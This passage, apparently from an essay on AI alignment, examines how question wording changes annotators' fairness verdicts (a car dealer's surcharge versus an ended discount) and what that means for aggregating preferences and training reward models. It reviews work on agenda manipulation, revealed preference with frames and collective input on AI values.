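| Annotators per wording | Majority calls surcharge unfair | Majority accepts end of discount | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 58% | 41% |
| 5 | 85% | 65% | 55% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 95% | 95% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

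Pooling many annotators doesn't remove the effect, because the majority in a large sample nearly always matches the majority in the population, and here the population's majority changes with the wording. Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic argument for trusting large groups, applies only when voters' errors are independent. Fitting a reward model instead of taking a majority vote doesn't help, because its ranking follows the Borda count, which depends on the same pooled vote shares.

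### Mixing the wordings

One remedy is to show each wording to half of the annotators and pool the answers. For the car, (29 + 58)/2 = 43.5 percent of the pooled answers are "acceptable", so the label is "unfair". Equal mixing has advantages over leaving the wording to chance. It treats every case the same way, and a developer who records which wording each annotator saw can measure the gap between the two.

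But the figure of 43.5 percent depends on the list of wordings. A developer might add two more descriptions, one in which the dealer "withdrew a $200 rebate" and one in which it "returned to list price". If 58 percent of annotators accept the price increase under each of these, equal weights now give

(29 + 58 + 58 + 58) / 4 = 50.75 percent,

and the label becomes "acceptable".

Reward learning has a similar problem with near-copies of answers. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose giving each answer less weight the more it resembles the others. The same method applied to wordings would count the three discount descriptions as roughly one and bring the result back to around 43.5 percent. However, the developer would then have to decide which wordings are similar and justify giving discount descriptions as a group exactly as much weight as surcharge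 descriptions.

Another approach is to treat wordings like annotators and draw a large random sample of them. If the true share varies between wordings with a standard deviation of τ, the standard error of the pooled share with k wordings and n annotators is about

√(τ²/k + p(1 − p)/n).

With τ at 14.5 points, ten wordings and 1,000 annotators, the standard error is about 4.8 points, nearly all of it due to the small number of wordings. Hiring more annotators would barely reduce it, while using a hundred wordings would bring it down to about 2.1 points. Adding wordings works only if there is a definite population of wordings to sample from. Descriptions written by car buyers, dealers and journalists would probably give different averages, and a larger sample from one group would only estimate that group's average more precisely.

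A developer who knew how every annotator would answer under every wording would still have to choose how much weight to give each wording. There may be good reasons for a particular choice, but they would have to come from a view about which wordings should count.

The choice of weights matters less when every wording produces the same majority, as in Gao's Chinese samples. Any mixture of the two bonus wordings there gives a majority for "acceptable", and the weights affect only its size. In all three Canadian pairs, the majority reverses with the wording, so the weights can decide the label.

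### Writing the question and controlling the outcome

Someone who wants a system to learn that the dealer acted fairly can therefore ask annotators about the end of a discount. They don't have to lie, exclude anyone or change anyone's mind. Choosing the annotators can also change labels, as it did when filtering for consistency reversed some harm ratings, but an outsider is more likely to be suspicious of an unusual panel than of an ordinary sentence about a discount.

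Political scientists and economists have long studied a similar power in voting. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concludes that, in a range of circumstances, someone can control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda. The research began when a flying club was about to choose its aircraft fleet by majority vote. The researchers were members who had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

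*Decision framing in judgment aggregation* (Cariani, Pauly and Snyder, 2008) gives an example in which the competing agendas are equivalent. It is loosely based on the German parliament's 1991 debate about moving from Bonn to Berlin. Each institution must be in one of the two cities, and three committee members have the following views.

| | Move parliament? | Move government? | Keep both in the same city? |
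|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the parliament and the government separately, both move to Berlin. If it votes instead on whether to move the parliament and whether to keep the two together, the parliament moves and the government stays in Bonn. Answers to any two of the three questions settle the third, so both agendas cover the same decision. Cariani and colleagues argue that there is often no reason to treat one frame as the correct one, and that this leaves room for strategic manipulation.

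Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, shows how hard it is to rule out agenda manipulation. He considers rules that decide each proposition only from people's judgments on that proposition and that respect every unanimous view, including views people hold only by implication. For almost all agendas, the only such rules let one person dictate the outcome. Cariani and colleagues find that some rules give the same result under every equivalent agenda, but these rules generally can't treat all members equally unless the group may leave some issues undecided.

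The committee members are each consistent, and the reversal comes entirely from how the votes are combined. In the car pair, many people's own verdicts differ between the two versions, so a better voting rule would not be enough. The outcome is also easier to control, because someone writing an annotation task needs only a suitable phrase, whereas a chair who wants to manipulate the committee needs several linked questions and a good idea of how people will vote.

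The two problems can also occur together. In two experiments, Bonnefon asked people to choose a procedure for combining a set of judgments. Framing the judgments positively rather than negatively could reverse which procedure people preferred, and this led to large changes in the collective judgment they endorsed.

### Disagreement between people and within one person

Annotators may give different verdicts on the dealer because they have different values or because they read different descriptions. To tell these apart, a developer needs to know how the same person would answer both versions. If nobody objects only to the end of the discount, the Canadian percentages imply this table:

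| | End of discount unfair | End of discount acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Surcharge unfair** | 42% | 29% |
| **Surcharge acceptable** | 0% | 29% |

The top-left and bottom-right cells contain the consistent respondents, and the top-right cell contains the people who change their verdict with the wording.

A dataset with one wording per item can't show these three groups. It contains only the row totals if annotators see the surcharge, where 71 percent of people look strict, or only the column totals if they see the end of the discount, where 58 percent look lenient. People who change their verdict with the wording are counted as strict in the first case and lenient in the second, so they can't be told apart from people with a settled view.

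In this example, ordinary disagreement between people still affects verdicts more than the frame does. If we score "acceptable" as 1 and "unfair" as 0 and use each wording half the time, differences between people account for about 70 percent of the variance in verdicts, and changes in the same person's verdict between wordings account for about 30 percent. More people may change their verdicts than the table assumes, which would raise the 30 percent figure.

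*Whose?*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, describes a more general version of this confusion. People's behavior depends on their circumstances as well as their preferences, so a developer who ignores the circumstances may mistake their effects for preferences. In the chapter's example, a professor with a light teaching load writes 800-word peer reviews, while an overworked postdoc who may be just as expert writes 400-word ones. Wording can mislead a developer in the same way if one country's annotators label cases about surcharges and another's label cases about discounts. Even if the two populations are identical, the developer could find a 29-point difference and attribute it to culture.

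### Plural and personalised models

Some researchers want AI systems to represent a range of values, or to adapt to each user, instead of learning one pooled preference. This would help with genuine disagreement between people, but it wouldn't remove framing effects. For example, if a system tells users that "most people consider this unfair", that majority may exist only under one wording of the question.

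Personalisation can still be worthwhile. Suppose a model learns each person's verdict on the surcharge perfectly and predicts the same verdict on the end of the discount. Given the shares in the table above, it would be right for 71 percent of people, compared with 58 percent for a model that predicts "acceptable" for everyone. It would be wrong only about people whose verdict depends on the wording, and more data about surcharges would not correct those errors.

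There is good evidence that groups of annotators disagree about fairness. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 people whether a content moderator should treat two similar comments about different social groups alike. Each person judged 20 pairs of comments from a set of 1,500, selected because they had divided earlier annotators.

Annotators' age, politics and education all had statistically significant effects on their own opinions. For example, the odds that annotators with only a high school education would allow different treatment were 0.79 times the odds for those with a bachelor's degree. If 30 percent of the graduates allowed it, about 25 percent of the high school group would. The odds of calling the dealer unfair are about 3.4 times as high under the surcharge wording as under the discount wording. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison,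 but a change of wording can matter more than a real demographic difference.

Lerner and colleagues also asked annotators to predict the average American's answer. The association between age and answers reversed when annotators made this prediction instead of giving their own opinion. This is not a framing effect, because the two questions are about different things, but a developer who used only one of them would be misled about how the age groups differ. The annotators all chose from the same four answers, so we can't tell from the study whether the education gap would persist if the answers were worded differently.

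The study also found that an ensemble giving equal weight to models trained on different demographic groups predicted verdicts at the intersections of those groups better than a single model giving equal weight to every annotation. The ensemble corrects for some groups supplying fewer labels than others. It would not correct for a wording that shifted every group's verdicts in the same direction, because each model would learn that shift.

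Developers usually don't separate groups. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that they average preferences into a single reward model, and that pluralistic methods have not yet reached widely available systems. The study analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries described the AI behaviour they wanted. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and most other values came up in fewer than a quarter of the answers. But people who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it, such as cited sources, expert opinion or a willingness to state unpopular views.

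This is roughly the reverse of a framing effect, because people used the same word for different values. Pooling can therefore exaggerate agreement as well as disagreement. The study used a single open-ended question, so its answers reflect what came to mind at the time. If asked directly, many people might endorse a value that few mentioned.

### Public input on AI values

Several AI companies have asked members of the public to help decide how their systems should behave. This broadens the range of people whose views count, but the results depend just as much on how the questions are worded.

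In 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project ran *AI Risk Prioritization*, an exercise whose results OpenAI agreed to consider. In it, 1,000 Americans submitted and ranked endings to a sentence that began with "making AI safe for the public" and asked what they wanted to ensure. One of the main findings was that people want regulation. That may well be true, but opening with safety invites people to think about protection rather than, say, cost or convenience.

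*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to vote on statements about how an AI system should behave, then trained a model on the results. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process, some promoting good behaviour ("The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible") and others prohibiting bad behaviour ("The AI should not say racist or sexist things"). Participants submitted 1,127 statements of their own, and 275 remained after moderation.

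To choose among them, the researchers grouped participants by their voting patterns, which produced two opinion groups, and scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other. Statements needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution, the list of principles used in training. A statement with 85 percent agreement in both groups scores 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, almost exactly the threshold. If another wording reduced agreement to 80 percent in both groups, the score would fall to 0.64 and the statement would be excluded. The median score was 0.70, so a shift of a few points could have changed whether many statements were included.

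Huang and colleagues don't report a test of equivalent wordings, but their data could be used for one. Participants submitted near-duplicates such as "AI should not have bias" and "The AI should be unbiased", which the researchers merged by hand so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight. Comparing the votes on such pairs before merging would give a rough estimate of how much wording mattered.

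The researchers then rewrote the selected statements as instructions for training. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible but acknowledge that merging and rewording could make the principles less faithful to the public's views. Participants did not vote on the final versions.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge concrete cases instead of general principles. They ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, the company's written rules for model behaviour. The rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the rules and adopted some of them.

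Concrete cases make it clearer what people are approving, but they also make the exercise more like the fairness surveys, where changing how a case is described can reverse the majority. OpenAI chose the prompts and acknowledges that they shaped the feedback. It does not report comparing equivalent descriptions of the same case, so the 80 percent figure measures agreement on the prompts as written. OpenAI also did not check its final proposals with the participants, who might have rejected a general rule drawn from their answers to particular cases.

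## Which verdict should an AI system learn when the wordings disagree?

Suppose a developer knows how one annotator would answer every possible question about the dealer. The annotator always calls the surcharge unfair and the end of the discount acceptable. The developer still doesn't know what the annotator values, because at least three explanations fit those answers.

| What she values | What the wording does | What a system should learn |
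|---|---|---|
| Only what buyers end up paying, and she can accept $200 more | "Above list price" misleads her | Both acceptable |
| Only what buyers end up paying, and she objects to $200 more | "Discount" misleads her | Both unfair |
| Sellers keeping to the list price | The wording tells her whether they did | Surcharge unfair, end of discount acceptable |

Asking her more questions of the same kind won't help, because all three accounts predict the same answers.

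### Why more data does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person with two unknowns. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the planner p turns those wants into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour π, and any pair with

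p(R) = π

explains it perfectly. For every possible R, some planner fits. The proof takes one line, since a planner could produce π whatever the person wants. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour rules out no reward function.

Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy in such cases, does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the wants and the planner, and show that three absurd explanations are among the simplest. In the annotator's case, these are that she wants nothing and just happens to answer this way, that she wants to give exactly the answers she gives, and that she wants the opposite and always fails to get it. Each takes barely more code than a description of her answers, and no explanation that reproduces those answers can be much shorter. Reversing both the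 wants and the planner in any sensible explanation also produces another that fits the same answers and is about the same length.

The result assumes a programming language in which a few basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person is much more complex than the absurd ones. For example, a sensible account would have to specify why an irrelevant number sways people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine.

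Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" that behaviour alone can't supply. These are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They don't think this makes inferring what people want hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and they often agree, so they must already share such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann also point to early work in which a program starts by assuming that people are rational apart from random errors, then adjusts that assumption to fit people who err systematically.

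Asking the annotator what she meant might be easier and could be very informative, but it requires the developer to trust her explanation more than her verdict, which is itself a normative assumption. That assumption is risky because people readily justify choices they never made, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

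Common sense rules out the absurd explanations, but it can't settle which row of the table is correct, because real people could hold any of those views. When the prompt includes the wording, ordinary reward modelling implicitly treats the last row as correct, because the reward model learns a separate verdict for each description.

### Counting only what survives every wording

Economists face a similar problem when they judge policies by what people choose, because people's choices can change with the default option or the order of a list. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose relying on the choices themselves, without guessing at what lies behind them. In their terms, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. They say a policymaker should respect such choices and "live with whatever ambiguity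 remains". In *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) independently define a similar relation, which ranks x above y if the person picks x over y in every frame.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never ranks options in a circle, such as x above y, y above z and z above x. It also never implies that a person could have done better than something they willingly chose. Any other rule with this second property leaves at least as many comparisons undecided.

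In the car example, if nobody objects only to the end of the discount, 42 percent of people unambiguously judge the increase unfair and 29 percent unambiguously accept it, so neither verdict has a majority. The rule assigns no verdict to the other 29 percent, who switch with the wording. Bernheim and Rangel's standard for groups is even less decisive, because it rejects an option only if everyone unambiguously chooses another. A developer could instead adopt a verdict only if a majority gives it under every wording. That would give "acceptable" for the bonus pair in Gao's Chinese samples, but no verdict for any of the three Canadian pairs.

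Adding wordings can only make the rule less decisive. A sufficiently slanted description of the dealer could make almost everyone inconsistent and leave the system with almost nothing to learn. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to discard choices made by people who misunderstood their options. In their example, a person chooses differently when part of the information is in writing, and we learn that the room was dark, so the person may not have been able to read it. They would accept psychological evidence or a simple knowledge test as grounds for discarding a choice.

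Checking that people understand the facts could help with the inflation pair. A survey could ask whether the workers can buy more or less after a 5 percent raise with 12 percent inflation, and drop the verdicts of people who answer incorrectly. Such a check would do little for the car pair, where everyone can see that the buyer pays $200 more.

The rule also requires someone to decide which details are wording and which are part of the act. If every detail were part of the act, no two questions would be about the same act, and verdicts could never conflict. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. For example, a red car stays red whoever chooses it, so its colour is part of the option, but when a person chooses is tied to that person, so the timing is a circumstance of the choice.

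By this test, the phrase an annotator reads is a circumstance of her judgment, because it disappears when an AI system judges the dealer from the sales records. The dealer's past prices are in those records, so they belong to the act. The two versions of the car question differ in both phrasing and past prices, but only the difference in phrasing is a good reason to discard a conflict. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw the line in different places. Salant and Rubinstein similarly warn against treating relevant information as a frame. For example, a matchmaker who picks a different man for a different woman is not showing a framing effect, because who the woman is matters to the choice.

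Contrary to both proposals, *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* argues that frames matter for a person's welfare, even though the person doesn't control them at the moment of choice. Salant and Rubinstein themselves call it a strong assumption that choice is a guide to well-being.

Applying the rule to fairness raises another difficulty. Respect for choice is most persuasive when people choose for themselves, because they bear the consequences. An annotator who judges the dealer is usually neither the dealer nor the buyer, so her unambiguous verdict deserves attention for reasons other than respect for choice.

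### Inferring the rest from consistent respondents

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) try to learn more by adding assumptions. Their method starts with the consistent respondents and works even if each person answers only one version of the question.

Suppose the discount wording never makes anyone harsher. Then anyone who accepts the surcharge or objects to the end of the discount has answered against the pull of the wording, and must be consistent. These are the same 29 and 42 percent as before, so the share of consistent respondents who accept the increase is

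0.29 / (0.29 + 0.42) ≈ 0.41.

Given the sample sizes, the 95 percent interval runs from about 33 to 49 percent. Under this method, the system should learn that the dealer acted unfairly, by roughly 59 to 41.

The calculation rests on four assumptions, and they aren't equally safe for the car.

- **The wording does not change what people really prefer.** Goldin and Reck illustrate this with someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, which is no framing effect because the season matters. Anyone who thinks that exceeding a list price is worse than returning to it will say the same about the car.
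- **Which version people hear has nothing to do with their views.** Random assignment guarantees this, and it is a reasonable assumption for the Canadian samples.
- **Consistent respondents are right about their own preferences.** This fails if people make the same mistake under both wordings. For instance, someone might condemn both increases only because they overlook the seller's costs.
- **The wording pushes everyone who switches in the same direction.** Goldin and Reck point out that a survey could disprove this by finding any subgroup that was harsher on the end of the discount.

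If the last assumption fails, the true share of consistent respondents who accept the increase is lower than 41 percent. Suppose that 10 percent of people object only to the end of the discount. To match the survey results, 39 percent must object only to the surcharge, 32 percent to both and 19 percent to neither. Acceptance among consistent respondents is then 19/51, or about 37 percent. The 41 percent estimate is too high because the method treats people who object only to the end of the discount as consistent and divides them equally between the two verdicts, which pulls the estimate towards one half. This error would not change the majority verdict in the car example.

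The four assumptions don't establish what the other 29 percent of people, the switchers, really prefer. Acceptance in the whole population could be from 29 percent, if none of them truly accept the increase, to 58 percent, if all of them do. If they resemble the consistent respondents, it is 41 percent. "Acceptable" would win a majority only if more than 72 percent of the switchers favoured it. If people can switch in either direction, the range widens to between 0 and 87 percent.

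Goldin and Reck warn that consistent and inconsistent people often differ. Goldin and Reck applied the method to a company that switched its pension plan for new employees from opt-in to opt-out. Enrolment rose from 49 to 86 percent, so 63 percent of employees were consistent, and 78 percent of those preferred to enrol. But groups of employees who chose more consistently also had stronger preferences for enrolling. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, they estimated that 71 percent of the inconsistent employees preferred to enrol. The estimate was 56 percent under a different model, in which people make an active choice only when enough is at stake.

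Fairness verdicts could have the same problem. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the more consistent annotators were also harsher. If the same is true of verdicts about prices, the switchers are more lenient than the consistent respondents, and 41 percent is too low for the whole population.

One way to learn about the switchers is to vary how easily the wording sways people. Suppose half of the respondents get extra time to think. In this invented example, the extra time raises acceptance of the surcharge from 29 to 33 percent and lowers acceptance of the end of the discount from 58 to 45 percent. The share of consistent respondents then grows by 4 + 13 = 17 points, and 4/17 of the newly consistent, or about 24 percent, accept the increase. This inference holds only if extra time makes people less sensitive to wording without changing what they prefer. That is plausible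 for a choice of pension plan, but someone who thinks longer about a moral question may well change their mind.

With two wordings, Goldin and Reck's method always favours the same verdict as giving each wording to half of the annotators. Both favour "acceptable" exactly when more people always accept than always object. The margins differ because equal mixing counts each switcher as half a vote for each side, which moves the result for the car from 41 to 43.5 percent. Goldin and Reck note that this can matter in a referendum that needs a supermajority. Their method has another advantage when there are more than two wordings. Adding a second phrase for the end of the discount would shift a simple average, but it wouldn't change who is consistent if people treat the two phrases alike.

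It is less clear that consistent people should decide the matter. Someone can be consistent because they have thought carefully about prices or because they condemn every increase without listening to the details. Goldin and Reck mention the view that inconsistent people have no preference worth counting. On that view, the 41 percent would be the final answer. This seems too hasty for moral judgments, because a person torn between two considerations may understand the case better than someone who has noticed only one.

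### The verdict people would reach on reflection

Another answer is to learn the verdict people would give after seeing both descriptions and thinking them over. Tversky and Kahneman's definition of invariance refers to what a person would conclude on reflection. Keswani and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow changes of mind that come from experience and reflection but ignore those that come from fatigue or lapses of attention.

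Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to a form of this idea that is common in economics. Economists who treat departures from standard rational choice as mistakes often try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification and argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent with complete preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. If no such agent exists, removing the influence of the wording may leave no preference behind. The annotator may have reactions to a surcharge and to a lost discount, but no further opinion about a $200 increase itself.

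Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends a version of purification that doesn't assume an inner agent. He separates procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A person can recognise that two of their verdicts don't fit together and revise one, even if no inner agent already knew the answer.

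This seems a good reply to the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't tell a developer which verdict to expect. Someone who revises their views to make them coherent could end up calling both increases unfair or accepting both, perhaps depending on which description they saw last or who was arguing with them. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky asked people to judge what was rational in a well-known choice problem and then argued for one of the answers. Some participants changed their minds.

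Bernheim and Rangel argue that when someone is asked which of their conflicting choices should count, the answer is just another choice, made under its own conditions. The analyst needs a reason to give it priority beyond the fact that the person made it, and asking the person whether it deserves priority raises the same problem again. Similarly, a developer who asks annotators to reconcile their verdicts on the dealer has to describe the dealer somehow, and that description may favour one verdict.

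Taking longer doesn't reliably produce stable answers either. In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues found that slower responses were associated with less stability, even after accounting for how hard each case was for the participant. This doesn't show that deliberation does harm, since people may have been slow because they were unsure, but a slow answer shouldn't be assumed to be a carefully considered one.

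Reflection is still the best of these standards when it works, because it lets people use reasons that the original wording obscured. The sign that it has worked would be that people who began from different descriptions end up agreeing. If 60 percent of people accepted the increase after reflection, whether they had first read about the surcharge or the discount, the developer would have a verdict that depended little on either wording. If the two groups still disagreed widely, or people insisted on keeping both answers, as many did with the disease problem, there would be no reflective verdict to learn. We can't tell from the 1986 surveys which would happen for the car.

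### Accepting that fairness depends on reference terms

The annotator may also have made no mistake. Perhaps fairness in markets is largely a matter of respecting established terms, so the same $200 increase is unfair when it departs from those terms and acceptable when it restores them. She would then be applying one standard to dealers who behaved differently. On this view, a system should learn that the surcharge is unfair and that ending the discount is acceptable, and a method that removes the difference would remove something she cares about.

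This position explains some cases better than any theory of bias does. Most people would want a system to consider whether an employer had promised a wage. But the position fails in cases like Schelling's tax example, where both wordings describe the same facts and so the same past terms. Anyone who holds it therefore needs to add that the verdict may depend on an act's history but not on the words used to describe it.

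Given this limit, a system should give the same answer to a user who writes that the car dealer "ended a $200 discount" and one who describes the same change as "raised the price by $200", because the history is the same. A system that has learned to react to the word "discount" would fail this test, even if it reproduced the survey percentages perfectly. If it had learned to base its verdict on past terms, it would ask what the car used to sell for and what buyers had been told to expect when it didn't know.

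A more serious objection is that established terms may be unjust. If fairness only meant keeping to those terms, workers who had always been underpaid would have no complaint until their pay fell. An AI system that set prices for many firms could also help create the customs people later used to judge it. So the system should treat reference terms as one consideration among several, which can count heavily when people have relied on them and very little when a firm has invented them.

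In the car example, this supports a modest difference between the two verdicts if the list price was a public commitment that buyers knew about, but it gives much weaker support for opposite verdicts.

### What the annotators are for

The right choice among these positions depends partly on why a developer consults annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles for them. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may exercise authority as representatives of the public, so their decision counts because of who they are and not because it is correct.

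Each role calls for different people and different questions. The questions in the table below adapt Coyne's examples to the dealer, and the last column is an inference from the roles.

| Role | Whom to recruit | Question to ask | If the verdict changes with the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits our policy? | The policy needs a clearer rule |
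| Evidence about what is fair | People with relevant knowledge or good judgment | Given what you know, was this fair? | Verdicts are weak evidence unless the difference matters morally |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample | Would most people call this fair? | The change is part of the finding |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to call this fair? | The group has not settled the matter |

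Coyne's example of extension is OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. If annotators in this role judge the dealer differently depending on the wording, the designers should decide what they themselves think and write it down. The designers would be wise to read both descriptions first, since experts are also prone to framing effects.

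When annotators' verdicts are used to learn what is fair, there is a case for relying on those that are consistent across wordings or made after reflection, because a verdict that changes with an irrelevant phrase is poor evidence. But an accurate report of public opinion gives the share of people who object under each wording, so dropping those who switch would make it less accurate.

The filter is even harder to defend when annotators have authority, because excluding the switchers would remove 29 percent of the public from a procedure whose authority rests only on representing everyone. It would be better to show the group both descriptions and let its members discuss them before voting. Whoever writes the descriptions would still have some control over the outcome. Coyne warns that a company can appear to share responsibility with annotators while keeping the important decisions to itself.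 A company would be doing this if it chose the surcharge wording and then announced that the public had condemned the dealer.

Coyne thinks annotators' role should depend mainly on the kind of standard behind the question. They should supply evidence about the standard itself if it holds regardless of what anyone believes. They should supply evidence about a community's beliefs if those beliefs make up the standard, as with offensiveness. Extension or authority is more suitable when reasonable people keep disagreeing and nothing settles the matter. Judgments about prices don't clearly fit any one of these cases, because philosophers disagree about which kind of standard fairness is. Coyne advises splitting annotation into separate questions, each with its own procedure, instead of asking for one overall preference.

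Using the 1986 surveys, or new ones like them, as a training target assumes that an AI system should judge as the majority does. A developer needs that premise to train a system to call the surcharge unfair because 71 percent of respondents did. The surveys don't support the premise, and Kahneman and colleagues did not claim that their rules were normative. Their respondents gave evidence about public opinion in two Canadian cities, and nobody told them that their answers would govern anything. Framing effects also make the premise harder to apply, because the majority's verdict changes with the wording.

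The surveys are a better guide to how people will react to a price increase than to whether it is fair. If a dealer asks an AI system how customers will take a $200 increase, the system should say that they will probably resent a surcharge more than the end of a discount, because customers will see the wording too. If the dealer asks whether the increase is fair, the system should base its answer on the old and new prices, what buyers had been promised and who bears the cost. That answer shouldn't change when the dealer rewords the announcement.

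## Which changes to data collection and training help?

Several methods could make an AI system's fairness verdicts depend less on wording. Researchers have tested some of them on grid-world games, attempts to trick chatbots and moral dilemmas, but apparently none on price or wage scenarios. We can therefore only infer how well they would work on the car pair.

### Repeating items and recording the wording

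A developer can show each case in two equivalent wordings and record which one each annotator read, so that the frame is no longer hidden context. Comparing the two groups of annotators then measures the framing effect. Some annotators should also judge the same wording twice. If 15 percent of annotators change their verdict when the wording stays the same and 40 percent do when it changes, wording accounts for roughly the extra 25 percentage points.

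Ghafouri and colleagues recommend both checks. They propose that developers exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, redesign questions that produce constructed preferences, repair tasks that produce measurement artifacts, and train on genuine preferences. Checking every item would be expensive, so they suggest repeating a small subset. Nobody knows how small that subset can be, or whether filtering the data this way produces better reward models.

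Repetition can show a developer that 29 percent of annotators switch verdicts in the dealer case, but the developer still has to decide what to do with those annotators.

### Showing both wordings together

An annotator who reads both descriptions of an act side by side and gives one verdict can't call the act both unfair and acceptable. Psychologists call this joint evaluation. In separate evaluation, people judge each option alone. Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that people's preferences can reverse between the two. He used two music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries in perfect condition and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one would pay about $24 for the smaller dictionary or $20 for the larger. People who saw both would pay $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger, because the number of entries means little without another dictionary to compare it with.

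Joint evaluation could help with the car pair in the same way, because annotators would see that the buyer pays the same price under both descriptions. But it also changes what people pay attention to, and not always for the better. In 1992 Bazerman, Loewenstein and White asked people to judge settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. When people judged the settlements separately, they tended to find $500 for each side more acceptable than $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour. When they compared the two directly, most preferred the unequal settlement, because the comparison made it obvious that equality would lose them $100. Whether their second answer is better depends on how much equality matters, which is the kind of question a developer hopes annotators will answer.

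Hsee and Zhang reported in 2004 that people who compare options side by side tend to overestimate how much the difference will matter to someone who experiences only one of them. An annotator who sees two nearly identical accounts of the dealer might give too much weight to the few words that differ. Other annotators might guess that the researcher wants them to judge both accounts the same way.

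The two descriptions need to appear on the same screen. McCaffery and Baron's participants saw both descriptions of the child tax, but on separate screens, and many still objected in both directions. Annotators should also be able to answer that they can't give a single verdict.

### Training annotators and changing the question

Another approach is to change how people answer so that their answers fit the learning algorithm's assumptions. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this with a delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A vehicle moves around a grid, losing 1 point per move and gaining 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values and then compared pairs of short paths.

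People can reasonably compare paths in at least two ways, by partial return, which is the total points collected along the path, or by regret, which is how far the moves fell short of the best available ones. Suppose one path takes three steps away from the destination and collects two coins, scoring −1, while another takes three steps towards the destination and collects nothing, scoring −3. The first path has the higher partial return, but the second may have less regret because it leaves the vehicle closer to the 50 points. An algorithm that assumes people judge by partial return will misinterpret the choices of someone who judges by regret.

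The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards one standard or the other:

- Displaying each path's partial return or regret, with about 40 people per group, shifted judgments towards whichever number people saw.
- Teaching people to calculate one of the two, with 10 people per group, also worked for both. When people then judged a different game, the lesson carried over for partial return but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired them out.
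- Changing only the question, with 9 people per group, had a small effect. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but not significantly.

In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to promote a third standard instead moved people significantly towards regret. A developer who rewords a question therefore has to measure the effect of the new wording. The groups were also very small, and the statistical tests compared individual judgments, so a few unusual participants could have strongly influenced the results.

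Answers that fit the algorithm better usually led to better learned rewards, but not always. People trained to use partial return followed it closely, yet the rewards learned from their answers performed worse than those learned from untrained people's answers. The researchers could tell because they had set the true point values themselves.

Nobody knows the correct fairness ratings for the dealer's pricing. A developer could train annotators to ignore the words "surcharge" and "discount" and compare what buyers pay before and after. This would probably shrink the framing effect, but the annotators would be applying the developer's theory that only the prices matter, so their agreement would no longer be evidence for that theory. Asking "Is the final price fair?" raises the same worry, because it excludes the dealer's past terms before anyone has judged whether they matter.

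Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. The two are hard to separate in moral judgments, where people may form a view while answering. Even telling people what their answers are for can change those answers. The paper cites work by Treiman and colleagues, who found that people sometimes override their own judgment to teach an AI system a norm. In one experiment, people rejected more unfair offers in an ultimatum game when they believed they were training an AI.

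A more modest use of the method would be to ask annotators several narrow questions openly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate datasets under different standards, since winning a lottery can be judged better than losing under one standard while buying the ticket is judged a bad decision under another. In the dealer example, annotators could say whether buyers can afford the new price, whether the dealer broke a commitment, and whether it profited from the shortage. Someone would still have to decide how much each answer counts, but that decision would be visible.

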